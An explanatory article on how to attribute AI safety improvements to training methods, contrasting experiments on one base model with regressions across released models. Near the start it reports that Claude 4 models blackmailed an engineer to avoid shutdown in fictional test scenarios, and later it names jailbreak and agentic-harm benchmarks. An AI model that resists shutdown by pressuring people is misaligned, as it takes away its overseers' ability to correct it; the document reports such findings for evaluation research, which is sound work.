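# Attributing AI safety gains: experiments on one base model versus regressions across released models

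## What it means to say that a method made a model safer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers usually publish their models' scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of how often a model gives harmful answers or acts in ways its developer forbids. When a new model scores better than its predecessor, the developer often credits a new training method. Attributing a safety gain means working out how much of the improvement the method produced and how much would have appeared without it.

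Researchers have two ways to test whether a method made a model safer. They can train two versions of one model that differ only in whether they use the method, or they can statistically compare many released models, some built with the method and some without. The two approaches measure different quantities, and most errors come from interpreting one quantity as the other.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes an ordinary claim of this kind in *Teaching Claude why*. It reports that Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional test scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The company then made what it calls significant updates to its safety training, and it says later models do better on the same test.

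The updates may well be the reason, but a later model rarely differs from the earlier one by a single update. Its developer has probably trained it on newer and differently filtered text, may have changed its size, and has usually rebuilt the example conversations and practice tasks that turn a raw model into an assistant. The newer model may also write out more reasoning before it answers, which could give it more chances to recognise a dangerous request. Any of these changes could raise a safety score without the new method. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) compare two of OpenAI's released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, and acknowledge that they differ in architecture, training data and overall capability as well as in safety training.

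### How a language model is made

Developers build a model in stages, each starting from the checkpoint (the model's saved parameters) that the previous stage produced. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents this sequence for a family of six open models.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computation. An untrained network learns to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. Pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model used 15.1 trillion tokens. The model acquires its general command of language and most of its knowledge in this stage.

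Mid-training continues the same prediction task on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text, about 1.9 trillion tokens for K2-Horizon. This text has more long documents, worked reasoning and examples of following instructions. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) notes that developers have only recently begun to treat mid-training as a separate stage.

The result is a base model: a language model that has finished pretraining but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Mid-training blurs that boundary. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in mid-training to prepare the model for later training. Such a base model has already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, and it may start with tendencies that another base model lacks.

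Post-training covers everything applied after the base model exists. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to example prompts, which works well when somebody can write down the right answer. Safety and politeness are harder to specify this way, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, so developers also use preference training, in which people or other models pick the better of two answers. The developer can use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how well a judge would like an answer, and then train the language model to score highly on it. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

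Reinforcement learning is the general name for training on scored attempts. The model tries a task, a reward model or an automatic checker scores the result, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning reshapes the attempts a model already makes and cannot reinforce an attempt it never makes. This matters for attribution because, if it is right, a safety method that uses reinforcement learning could help one base model a great deal and another very little.

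Developers also differ in the order of their post-training stages. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the developers trained five specialist copies by reinforcement learning, merged them into one model, and finished with supervised fine-tuning. They also report that their post-training differs most between models of different sizes, so two models from one family can differ in how they were trained as well as in size.

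A recipe is the full set of data, methods, settings and stage order that a developer uses to train a model. A safety intervention is the one change to that recipe whose effect is in question. The change can be made at any stage. Yuan and colleagues' method mainly changes the reward in reinforcement learning. It grades an answer's safety and helpfulness separately, from 0 to 1, and multiplies the two grades, so a clearly unsafe answer gets a reward of zero however helpful it is. The older approach rewarded a model for correctly refusing or complying.

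### What a safety benchmark reports

A safety benchmark consists of a set of prompts or scenarios, a rule for grading what the model does, and a way of combining the grades into one number. Yuan and colleagues drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use and collected four answers to each from every model. A separate reasoning model graded each answer 1 if it was safe under the relevant content policy and 0 if it was unsafe, so the average grade is the share of safe answers. The researchers scored helpfulness separately, and only for the safe answers. The helpfulness score is needed because a model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score.

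Many benchmarks instead report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or attacks that draw a harmful answer, so a lower number means a safer model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reversed such measures so that higher always meant safer, and the score S below follows the same convention.

A correctly calculated score can still mislead. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic judge that favours long answers. Without unbiased human grades for comparison, grading more answers makes the score more precise but doesn't remove the bias. So a method can have a real effect on a score without having the same effect on safety. The definitions that follow concern the score.

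### The effect of a method

Statisticians define the effect of a treatment through potential outcomes: the result that a unit would show with the treatment, and the result that the same unit would show without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, writes the effect as the difference between the two. For a language model, the unit is a base model b together with r, the rest of the recipe that the developer applies to it. The effect of a safety intervention is then

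S(b, r, 1) − S(b, r, 0)

where 1 means that training included the intervention and 0 means that it did not. If the score is 84 with the method and 80 without it, the effect is 4 points. What the previous model scored does not enter into it.

A released model supplies only one of the two numbers. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and illustrates it with a fourth-grade pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. We can see the pupil's score at the end of the year, but never the score the same pupil would have had after the standard programme. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to whole stages of training. They estimate how the final model would have behaved without the updates from one stage, using a mathematical approximation instead of training the model again.

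Language models are easier to study than pupils in one respect, because a developer can copy a checkpoint, train one copy with the method and the other without, and test both. How much computing this takes depends on which stage of training the method changes. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 processors, including about nine days of post-training. A second version built from the same base model would take a fraction of that time, while one that needs different pretraining data could take nearly all of it again.

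Even identical copies do not fully remove Holland's problem. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples, so two runs from the same checkpoint can produce somewhat different models. Holland gives the example of a light switch, where flicking it once is normally enough to learn what it does, but would prove little if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening. Similarly, comparing two single training runs proves little if scores vary much from run to run.

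The measured effect of an intervention can also depend on what the control arm, the version trained without the intervention, receives instead. Holland writes that "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause". In the controlled experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the control arm received the older refusal training, so the difference between the treated and control arms measures the new method's advantage over the old one, not the effect of safety training on a model that has had none.

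### Three quantities that share a name

The phrase "the effect of the method" has at least three different meanings. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, argue that a quantitative study should define its target quantity without reference to any statistical model. That advice applies here because readers cannot tell from a coefficient in a table which quantity its author meant to estimate.

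The narrowest quantity is the effect on one base model under one recipe, as defined above. A developer about to release a particular model probably wants this one. A broader quantity is the average effect over a stated set of base models, such as every open base model below a certain size. Somebody deciding whether to recommend a method to other developers needs this average and needs to know which models it covers. The last quantity is the association among released models, which is how much higher models with the method score, on average, than models without it. Holland treats associations as descriptive statistics. This one describes existing models and does not by itself show what would happen if a developer added the method to a model or removed it.

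An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose four developers each own one base model, and we could see both potential outcomes for each model, measured as the percentage of safe answers.

| Base model | Score without the method | Score with the method | Effect | Version released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (small) | 60 | 70 | 10 | Without |
| B (small) | 62 | 70 | 8 | Without |
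| C (large) | 80 | 84 | 4 | With |
| D (large) | 82 | 84 | 2 | With |

The method's effect on D is 2 points, and its average effect over all four models is 6 points. But an outsider can see only the released versions, which score 60, 62, 84 and 84. The two with the method score on average 23 points higher than the two without it. All three figures are correct, though an announcement that the method "adds 23 points of safety" would be badly wrong.

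Size is a confounder in this example, meaning that it influences both whether a model received the intervention and its safety score. The large models would have scored well anyway, and their developers were also the ones who adopted the method. Comparing models of equal size would address this, but the table contains no two released models of the same size, only one of which used the method.

Confounding can also hide a benefit. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a system that sends harder questions to a larger model, which can then look worse in the logs than the smaller model only because its questions were harder. Similarly, if developers adopted a safety method mainly for models that had shown alarming behaviour, the method could look useless or even harmful.

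Some differences between two models, though, are part of how the method works rather than confounders. Suppose a method teaches a model to think about its content policy before answering, and the model's reasoning grows longer as a result. An analysis that controlled for the extra length would remove some of the method's effect. If the reasoning grew longer because of unrelated training in mathematics, the analysis would have to separate the effect of that length from the effect of the method.

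### The two designs

A fixed-base comparison is an experiment that trains two or more versions of one base model that differ only in the safety intervention. The versions share everything up to a branch point in training, and the researcher uses the same amount of computation on each from there. Such an experiment is a kind of ablation, which means removing or swapping one component of a recipe while holding the rest fixed. Alongside their comparison of released models, Yuan and colleagues trained a pair of models with the same architecture, pretraining data and post-training recipe except for the safety training. Anthropic's post also reports experiments that trained Claude Sonnet 4's base model on different mixtures of practice tasks. The design is meant to measure the effect on one base model under one recipe, so one pair of runs cannot show how the method would work on somebody else's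 model. To estimate an average effect, researchers have to repeat the experiment across a set of base models that they have named.

A cross-model regression is a statistical fit of safety scores on model characteristics across many separately built, released models. Each model contributes one row of data, with its safety score, a capability score (one number that summarises its results on general benchmarks) and a mark for whether its developer used the method. The fit estimates how much higher models with the mark score than models without it at the same level of capability. Ren and colleagues assembled such data for dozens of released models, but to test whether safety benchmarks track capability, not to estimate the effect of any one training method. The design needs no new training and covers models at the scale people use. It estimates an association among released models. To read that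 association as the method's average effect, one has to assume that models with and without the method, at equal capability, would have scored alike on average if none of them had received it.

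## Running a regression across released models

A cross-model regression starts with a list of models, and its results describe the models on that list. The clearest example is a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, who used 27 base models and 26 chat models. They analysed the two groups separately and drew on many model families so that no single architecture would dominate. The chat models ranged from a Qwen-1.5 model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B. Newer models have long since surpassed all of these, so the study's figures are out of date, but the procedure is still the same.

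### Scoring the models

The researcher next runs every model on the same general and safety benchmarks. Developers already publish many of these scores, but their prompts and settings may differ, so Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, replaced the published figures with their own measurements. They gave every model the same 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the same 198 from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

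Some models will have incomplete results. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, queried 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks. Only 169 returned complete responses, and only 134 had a valid grade for every question. Dropping the incomplete models is simple, but it can change what the sample represents. One of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful multi-step task a model completes with software tools. It requires built-in tool use, so only 19 of their 22 models have a score.

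AgentHarm also shows why researchers should read a benchmark's scoring rule before using its score as the outcome. A model that attempts a harmful task and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses, so incompetence can look like safety. Among the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score and the second-lowest GPQA score. We can't tell from the safety score alone how much of it came from refusing harmful tasks and how much from failing at them.

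### The capability score

Ren and colleagues computed their capability score from twelve benchmarks on subjects including mathematics, common sense and medicine. They arranged the results in a matrix B with one row per model and one column per benchmark, then standardised each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, a benchmark with scores ranging from 20 to 90 would affect the capability score more than one with scores ranging from 70 to 80.

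Principal component analysis then finds a weight for each benchmark. It chooses the weights, whose squares must add up to one, so that the weighted sum of the benchmarks varies as much as possible across the models. This weighted sum is the first principal component, and its value for model i is the capability score:

Cᵢ = Bᵢ₁w₁ + Bᵢ₂w₂ + … + Bᵢₖwₖ

where k is the number of benchmarks. The result resembles an average, except that benchmarks which rise and fall with the others get more weight. The mathematics leaves the sign open, so the researcher sets it so that a higher score means a more capable model.

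The more strongly benchmarks correlate, the better a single score can summarize them. If every pair of k benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first principal component would explain a share (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the total variance. Ren and colleagues found a mean correlation of 67.5% between capability benchmarks for chat models, and with twelve benchmarks the formula gives about 70%. The component they computed explained 70.8% of the variance for chat models and 78.3% for base models. The remaining 29% for chat models comes from differences that a single score cannot capture, such as a model being strong in mathematics but weak in common sense.

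The score has no natural unit. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, Llama-3 8B scored 1.10 and the small Qwen model scored −7.56, but these values only locate the models relative to the others in the sample. Adding new models would change the means and the weights, and therefore every model's score. To compare results over time, a researcher has to fix the weights and the scaling in advance.

### What Safetywashing measured

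Ren and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. This measure compares the models' ranks on the two scores, so it can show whether more capable models tend to rank higher on safety even if the relationship isn't a straight line. Some of their results for chat models follow. In every row, a higher benchmark score means safer behaviour.

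| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as a proxy for alignment | 78.7% |
| GCG | Resisting a computer-generated string added to a harmful request | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round refusals | −31.4% |
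| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks that another model writes and refines | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |

Training computation gave similar results to the capability score. When a developer had published no figure, the researchers estimated computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Its correlation with MT-Bench was 79.8%. A developer could therefore raise its MT-Bench score by training a larger model and present the result as progress in alignment, the practice the title *Safetywashing* refers to.

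The three negative jailbreak correlations are less certain than the large positive ones. With 26 independent models, a correlation of −28% has a 95% interval of roughly −60% to +12%, on the usual approximation. The result supports the claim that capability alone didn't make these models hard to jailbreak, but it is weak evidence that capability made them easier to jailbreak.

The analysis has no variable for what developers did to each model, so none of these correlations estimates the effect of a safety intervention. MT-Bench scores could correlate closely with capability across released models and still show a real gain when a developer applies such an intervention to one base model.

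The Brier score in the same study is a good example of this difference. It measures the squared gap between a model's confidence in its answers and whether those answers were right, and across chat models it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. The score is the sum of a calibration error, which shows whether confidence matches the frequency of correct answers, and a second term that shrinks when the model becomes very accurate. Comparing many models mostly measures the second term. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two calibration methods on a single model may isolate the first, but they doubt that researchers would keep to a norm of holding the model constant.

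These correlations also depend on what the researcher counts as capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had used the same leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena, to measure alignment, so the control variable in *PropensityBench* was a safety outcome in their study.

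### Adding the method to the regression

The simplest regression that includes the method is

S = a + bC + tT + e

Here S is the safety score, C is the capability score, and T is 1 if the developer used the method and 0 if it did not. The slope b is the change in safety score associated with one more unit of capability, and e is everything else that affects the safety score. The coefficient t is the difference in safety score between models with and without the method at equal capability. It equals the method's effect only if the influences in e are, on average, the same for both groups.

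Suppose that they are not. Some developers also curate their training data, removing harmful material before pretraining. Let D be 1 for a model with curated data and 0 otherwise, and let curation add d points to the safety score. A regression that leaves D out will, with enough models, arrive at

estimated t = true t + d × δ

where δ is the difference in the share of curated models between those with the method and those without it, at equal capability. In general, δ is the coefficient on T in a regression of D on C and T. Statisticians call the extra term omitted-variable bias.

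Suppose a safety method raises a model's score by 5 points and data curation raises it by 10. Of the models with the method, 80% have curated data, compared with 20% of the models without it. Among equally capable models that would score 60 with neither, those with the method average 60 + 5 + 8 = 73, and those without it average 60 + 2 = 62. A regression that controls for capability but not curation would give an estimate of 11 points for the method, more than twice its true effect, because 6 of those points come from curation.

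Collecting more models would only narrow the interval around 11. The bias can also make the estimate too low. If developers used the method mainly on models without curated data, with shares of 20% and 80%, the estimate would be 5 − 6 = −1, making a useful method look slightly harmful.

Even when nobody has recorded the missing variable, the formula shows how large its effect would have to be to account for the estimate. The share δ cannot exceed 1 in a comparison at equal capability, so a single omitted yes-or-no difference would have to add at least 11 points to explain away an 11-point estimate. Several smaller differences could do so together, and two models from different developers usually differ in more than one respect.

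If the researcher does know which models had curated data, the repair is straightforward. One can compare models with and without the method separately among curated and uncurated models, and average the two differences. In the example both differences are 5. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, give the general form, known as back-door adjustment:

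P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z)

The left side is the distribution the outcome Y would have if somebody set X to a chosen value. The right side uses only observed data, averaging over the values z of the confounders Z. Elazar and colleagues applied this equation to 32 pretrained models to estimate how often-repeated word pairings in training text influence the facts a model produces, without retraining anything. Their estimates depend on a diagram of causes and effects that they drew up through discussion. They could count the pairings in a body of text, but someone comparing commercial models seldom has access to the training data.

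Controlling for a capability score causes two problems. First, the score may miss part of capability. Wang and colleagues warn that MMLU and GPQA measure stored knowledge and capture little of a model's ability to plan or use tools. If the models with the method are also better at planning, the coefficient t can include the effect of better planning on safety. Second, the control removes any effect the method has on safety by making the model more capable.

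### When the data cannot separate the method

A regression also requires overlap, the condition that models with and without the method exist at each level of the other variables. If every strong model has had safety training and only weak ones have not, there is no strong model without safety training to compare with. The software will still estimate t by extending a line into the region with no data.

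Consider four invented models. Two without the method have capability scores of 0 and 1 and safety scores of 40 and 50. Two with the method have capability scores of 3 and 4 and safety scores of 80 and 82. The regression above fits a common slope of 6 points per unit of capability and estimates the method's effect at 18 points. But safety rises by 10 points per unit among the models without the method and by 2 among those with it. If the first trend continued, the two stronger models would have scored 70 and 80 without the method, so its average effect on them would be 6 points. Extending the second trend back to the two weaker models gives an average effect of 30 points.

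All three answers fit the same four observations. A larger sample with the same gap would not show which is right, because the answers differ only for models that do not exist. The researcher should plot capability for the two groups and restrict the estimate to the range they share. If they share no range, any estimate requires an assumption about the shape of the relationship where data are missing.

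Methods that developers always use together create a similar problem. Suppose every model with the new method also has curated data, and no other model does. Then δ is 1 and the estimate is 15 points, the combined effect of the two changes. Adding D to the regression doesn't help, because the columns for T and D are identical, which makes it impossible to estimate their effects separately. The combined estimate may still be useful to a developer who plans to adopt both changes.

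Developers also don't disclose much of what they did to their models. If 20% of the models marked as untreated had actually received the method, an otherwise perfect regression would estimate an effect of 5 points as 4, because part of the comparison group was treated too. Missing information can also remove models from the analysis. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models but could relate safety to size only among the open-weight ones, because the makers of the 26 proprietary models don't publish their size. The proprietary models were much safer, with a median violation rate of 23.7%, compared with 72.8% for the open-weight models.

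### Related models and what fixed effects repair

Ordinary standard errors are calculated as if each model were independent evidence, but many released models descend from one another. *PhyloLM* (2024) adapts methods from genetics to reconstruct these relationships by comparing models. It recovered the correct family tree for five Mistral models whose history the developers had disclosed. Nakao and Takemoto's sample includes 14 medical models that other groups had built by fine-tuning Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and each may have inherited safe or unsafe behavior from its parent.

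Models from the same family can provide much less information than unrelated models. Suppose a sample has 40 models in eight families of five, and either all five models in a family use the method or none do. If the parts of the scores that the regression doesn't explain have a correlation of 0.5 within families, the 40 models provide about as much information as 40/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 13, unrelated models.

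Clustered standard errors account for this by allowing the errors of models in the same family to be correlated. They usually widen the interval around t but leave t unchanged, so they don't address confounding. They also need a fair number of clusters to be reliable, and a handful of developers may not be enough. Deciding what counts as a cluster can also be difficult. When DeepSeek distills a stronger system by training one of Qwen's models on its outputs, the resulting model could be grouped with DeepSeek's models by developer or with Qwen's by base model.

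Wang and colleagues show how unstable correlations from small samples can be. Across their first seven models, AgentHarm safety scores had a correlation of −0.64 with the ability to recognise harmless records of agent behaviour, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even the 18-model correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 when they removed one developer's models at a time.

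Fixed effects deal with a different problem. They give every developer or family its own intercept:

Sᵢⱼ = aⱼ + bCᵢⱼ + tTᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

for model i from developer j. The intercept aⱼ absorbs whatever stays the same across a developer's models, such as a permanently cautious content policy. The estimate of t then comes only from developers that released some models with the method and some without. Developers that always or never used it contribute nothing to t directly, although they still help to estimate the slope on capability.

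In the invented example, fixed effects recover the true 5 points if some developers always curate their data and the rest never do. They fail if developers start curating and adopt the method in the same release. Each developer's safety score then rises by 15 points between its old and new models, and the regression attributes all 15 to the method, a larger error than the 11 points estimated without fixed effects. Controlling for release date would remove an improvement that all developers shared, but not one that coincided with the method at each company.

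### Developer and date in recent studies

A recent study by Nakao and Takemoto has most of these features. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Another model judged whether each response broke at least one principle of medical ethics, and the violation rate is the share that did. The researchers then regressed this rate on size and release date for 45 open models from four families. A model one standard deviation larger, on a logarithmic scale, had a violation rate 10.5 percentage points lower (95% interval 5.5 to 15.4). A release date one standard deviation later was associated with a further reduction of 13 points (8.5 to 17.6).

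They included a random intercept for each family, which assumes that family differences follow a common distribution and are unrelated to size and date. The intercept's estimated variance was zero, which they suggest means that size and date explain most of the differences between open families, though they caution that four families are too few to confirm this. A random intercept with zero variance makes no adjustment, so the fit is equivalent to an ordinary regression that pools all 45 models. Fixed effects would have compared models only within families.

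The release-date coefficient does not estimate progress in safety methods either, though Nakao and Takemoto interpret it as a sign of advances in alignment. Release date stands in for everything that changed between older and newer models, including data and training length. The trend also runs in opposite directions for different developers, and a single date coefficient averages over these differences. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares successive releases from four developers and reports that the attack success rate rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models, while it fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. According to *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), three models released in the second half of 2025 were less safe than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was more than a year older.

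Wang and colleagues reached a different result about developers. They extended their study to 41 models from 12 organisations and measured how often each model avoided blackmail or leaking information in fictional scenarios, and how well it resisted jailbreaks. They converted the scores to ranks and adjusted them for capability. Among organisations with at least three models, the effect size for organisation was 0.34 for the fictional scenarios and 0.57 for the jailbreaks, on a scale from 0 (no difference between organisations) to 1 (organisation explains all the remaining variation). When they removed one organisation at a time, the effect size ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 for the scenarios and from 0.41 to 0.69 for the jailbreaks.

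The two findings are compatible. Nakao and Takemoto's regression covers only open models and controls for date, whereas Wang and colleagues include proprietary models and control only for knowledge tests. Some of what Wang and colleagues attribute to organisations may therefore reflect how recent each organisation's models are. They write that "None of this is causal". An organisation effect combines the effects of data, policies, staff and post-training, so even measuring it perfectly would not show which of them matters.

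*aiXamine* (2026) tries to separate the effects of size and post-training by using two sets of comparisons instead of one regression. It first compares models of different sizes within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, on the grounds that models in a family share an architecture and post-training. It then compares models that different groups built on the same base with different post-training pipelines. It concludes that post-training mainly determines where a model falls between safety and usefulness, and that very small models may be unable to learn complex safety behaviour. The first comparison depends on models in a family having the same post-training, and the developers of K2-Horizon reported that their post-training differed most between sizes. The second holds the base model fixed, as an experiment would, but the pipelines differ in many respects.

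### More than one kind of safety

So far S has been a single number. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether one number can represent the differences between models. They used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates a test-taker's ability and the properties of each question together. For each prompt, they modelled the probability of a response that the benchmark rewards as

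P = σ(discrimination × (ability − difficulty))

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Difficulty is the ability at which a model has an even chance of giving the rewarded response, and discrimination measures how sharply that chance changes with ability. Unlike a simple pass rate, the resulting ability estimates stay on one scale when models have answered different questions.

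The researchers estimated a separate ability for each of the eight benchmarks and then looked for common factors among the 134 models with complete grades. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm but only 0.01 with truthfulness.

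The evidence against a single factor is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. A single factor fitted badly by every measure Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, but they say that their data cannot cleanly decide between two and three, and a variant of the test for choosing the number of factors favoured two. The factor names describe which benchmarks move together and do not establish that a model has, for instance, a general trait of truthfulness.

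This affects what t can mean. Two of the benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, reward refusing harmful requests, and their scores had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. If a method made models refuse more of everything, it might add 8 points on each of the first two benchmarks and take 12 points off the third. The average of all three would then rise by 1.3 points, but without SORRY-Bench, which largely repeats HarmBench, the average would fall by 2. The researcher should run a separate regression for each dimension, or state and defend the weights in a combined score.

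### Where the regression is useful

A cross-model regression describes existing models well. A hospital choosing among current systems can use the gap between proprietary and open models in Nakao and Takemoto's results without knowing what caused it. Such a regression can also show that safety differs widely between models with similar knowledge scores.

It can also forecast, and a confounded coefficient may be the right one for this purpose. If developers keep combining the method with curated data, the 11-point estimate from the invented example correctly predicts how much safer the next model with the method will be than one without it. The same estimate would mislead a developer who added the method without changing its data. Forecasts also depend on the old pattern continuing. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safe behaviour in the fictional scenarios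 among 21 models. The correlation was −0.16 after they added 19 more, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out no change. A sensible check is to fit the regression on older models and see how well it predicts the newest ones.

The regression can also suggest experiments worth running. Nakao and Takemoto compared their 14 medical models with the general-purpose models they came from and found no overall effect of medical training on safety. Seven had lower violation rates and seven did not. But the UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their Llama counterparts, while Meditron3 and OpenBioLLM, also built on Llama, were less safe. Something in how these models were trained probably affects safety, and a researcher could look for it by training copies of one Llama model on each group's data.

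## How training data and recipes distort comparisons between models

In the invented regression, unrecorded data curation more than doubled the apparent effect of a safety method. Real training recipes differ in several unrecorded ways, but a researcher can often work out whether each difference raises or lowers the estimate and run a test that would reveal it.

### Safety data inside a base model

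Some researchers study only base models to avoid differences in post-training. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) based its main analysis of capability on 77 base models from 21 families to avoid the complexities of instruction tuning. But a base model may already have been trained on instruction data, meaning example requests with good answers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) point out in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that the developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included such data in pretraining. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote part of their pretraining text to look more like questions and answers.

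If a base model's training data includes refusals, the model may turn down some harmful requests before its developer applies any safety method. A regression will overestimate the method's effect if the developers who use it also start from such base models, and underestimate it if these base models are more common among the models without the method.

In a fixed-base comparison, both arms start with the base model's existing refusals, so these don't count toward the method's measured effect. But they leave the method less room to improve safety. Suppose one base model answers 50% of harmful requests safely, another answers 20% safely, and the method brings both to 80%. If the control arms stay where they started, the measured effect is 30 percentage points on the first base and 60 on the second.

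The simplest check is to run the safety benchmark on the base model twice, once with the prompts as plain text to continue and once with them in chat format. A base model that refuses in chat format was probably trained on conversations with an assistant. If the training data are public, the researcher can also search them for refusals.

### Answers from a safety-trained teacher

Developers often use a stronger model, the teacher, to write the example answers for supervised fine-tuning. If the teacher has had safety training, its answers will include refusals and warnings, and the model being trained will learn to imitate them. A developer can pass on the effects of a safety method this way without using the method, and perhaps without knowing.

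In a regression, student models that learned from a safety-trained teacher count as models without the method, which makes the estimate of the method's effect too low. But the estimate will be too high if the developers who use the method are also the ones who rely on safety-trained teachers. An experiment can have a similar problem. If the treated arm learns from a teacher's answers and the control arm learns from answers that people wrote, the difference between them includes everything else the teacher passed on.

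A developer can measure this by training another copy of the student on the same prompts, but with answers from a version of the teacher that has had no safety training. An outsider has to rely on indirect signs, such as refusals that share unusual wording, which are weak evidence about any particular pair of models. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) collected one-word answers from 105 models in 96 categories, with up to eight answers per category. In results pooled by family, models from the same family shared more rare answers than expected, but no single pair stood out.

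### Filters and system prompts around an API

Researchers usually reach proprietary models through an API, an interface that sends each request to a model on the operator's computers. The operator may screen requests before they reach the model, block some answers, or add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't see. The benchmark then scores the model together with any of these additions.

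Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 40% of attacks and a filter blocks half of those answers. The attack success rate will be 20%, and a regression may attribute the 20-point reduction to the model's training. The estimated effect of a training method will then be too high if the method is more common among filtered models, and too low if it is more common among models that people download and run themselves. Filtering could account for some of the large gap Nakao and Takemoto found between proprietary and open models.

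The opposite error can occur when someone wants to know how safe the finished product is, because the test may omit parts of that product. An API may leave out the system prompt that the developer uses in its own app, and an outside host may leave out the developer's filter. Parikh sent no system prompt to any of the 105 models and reached them through OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to the developer or to one of several other hosts. Parikh notes that not all hosts use the requested sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

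For an open model, researchers can run the same version locally and through the API and compare the scores. With a closed model, identical refusals that arrive before any other text suggest a filter, although a model can also learn a stock refusal. Analysing local and API models separately is safer than assuming that one correction fits every host.

### Training prompts that resemble the test

A developer may be able to raise a model's benchmark score by training it on other requests of the same type and format, without using the benchmark's own questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task" and consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They distinguish it from leaking the test data, which everyone regards as a mistake.

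Pretraining data can also favor particular benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to do this deliberately. The researchers scored a sample of 10 million documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, then trained a classifier to extend the scores to the rest of the collection. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the benchmark examples, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 (1 means that the texts' vector representations point in the same direction). A search for copied questions would probably miss most of this effect.

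The organisers of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, reported that some instruction-tuning datasets contained TruthfulQA, a safety benchmark. A model trained on those datasets may have learned to answer questions about particular misconceptions without becoming more truthful on other subjects.

Safety training often consists of the same sort of harmful requests that a safety benchmark contains, which usually biases the comparison in favour of the method being tested. Holding the base model fixed doesn't remove this bias, since only the model trained with the method sees the similar prompts. The experiment measures a real effect on the benchmark score, but the effect may be much smaller on other requests. Researchers can check this by writing new test prompts, or by putting the same requests in a different format, and seeing how much of the gain remains.

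### General progress over time

A new method appears only in newer models, so a regression will attribute any general improvement in safety to the method. If safety has been getting worse for other reasons, as *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* reported for GPT and Claude models, the regression will understate the method's benefit.

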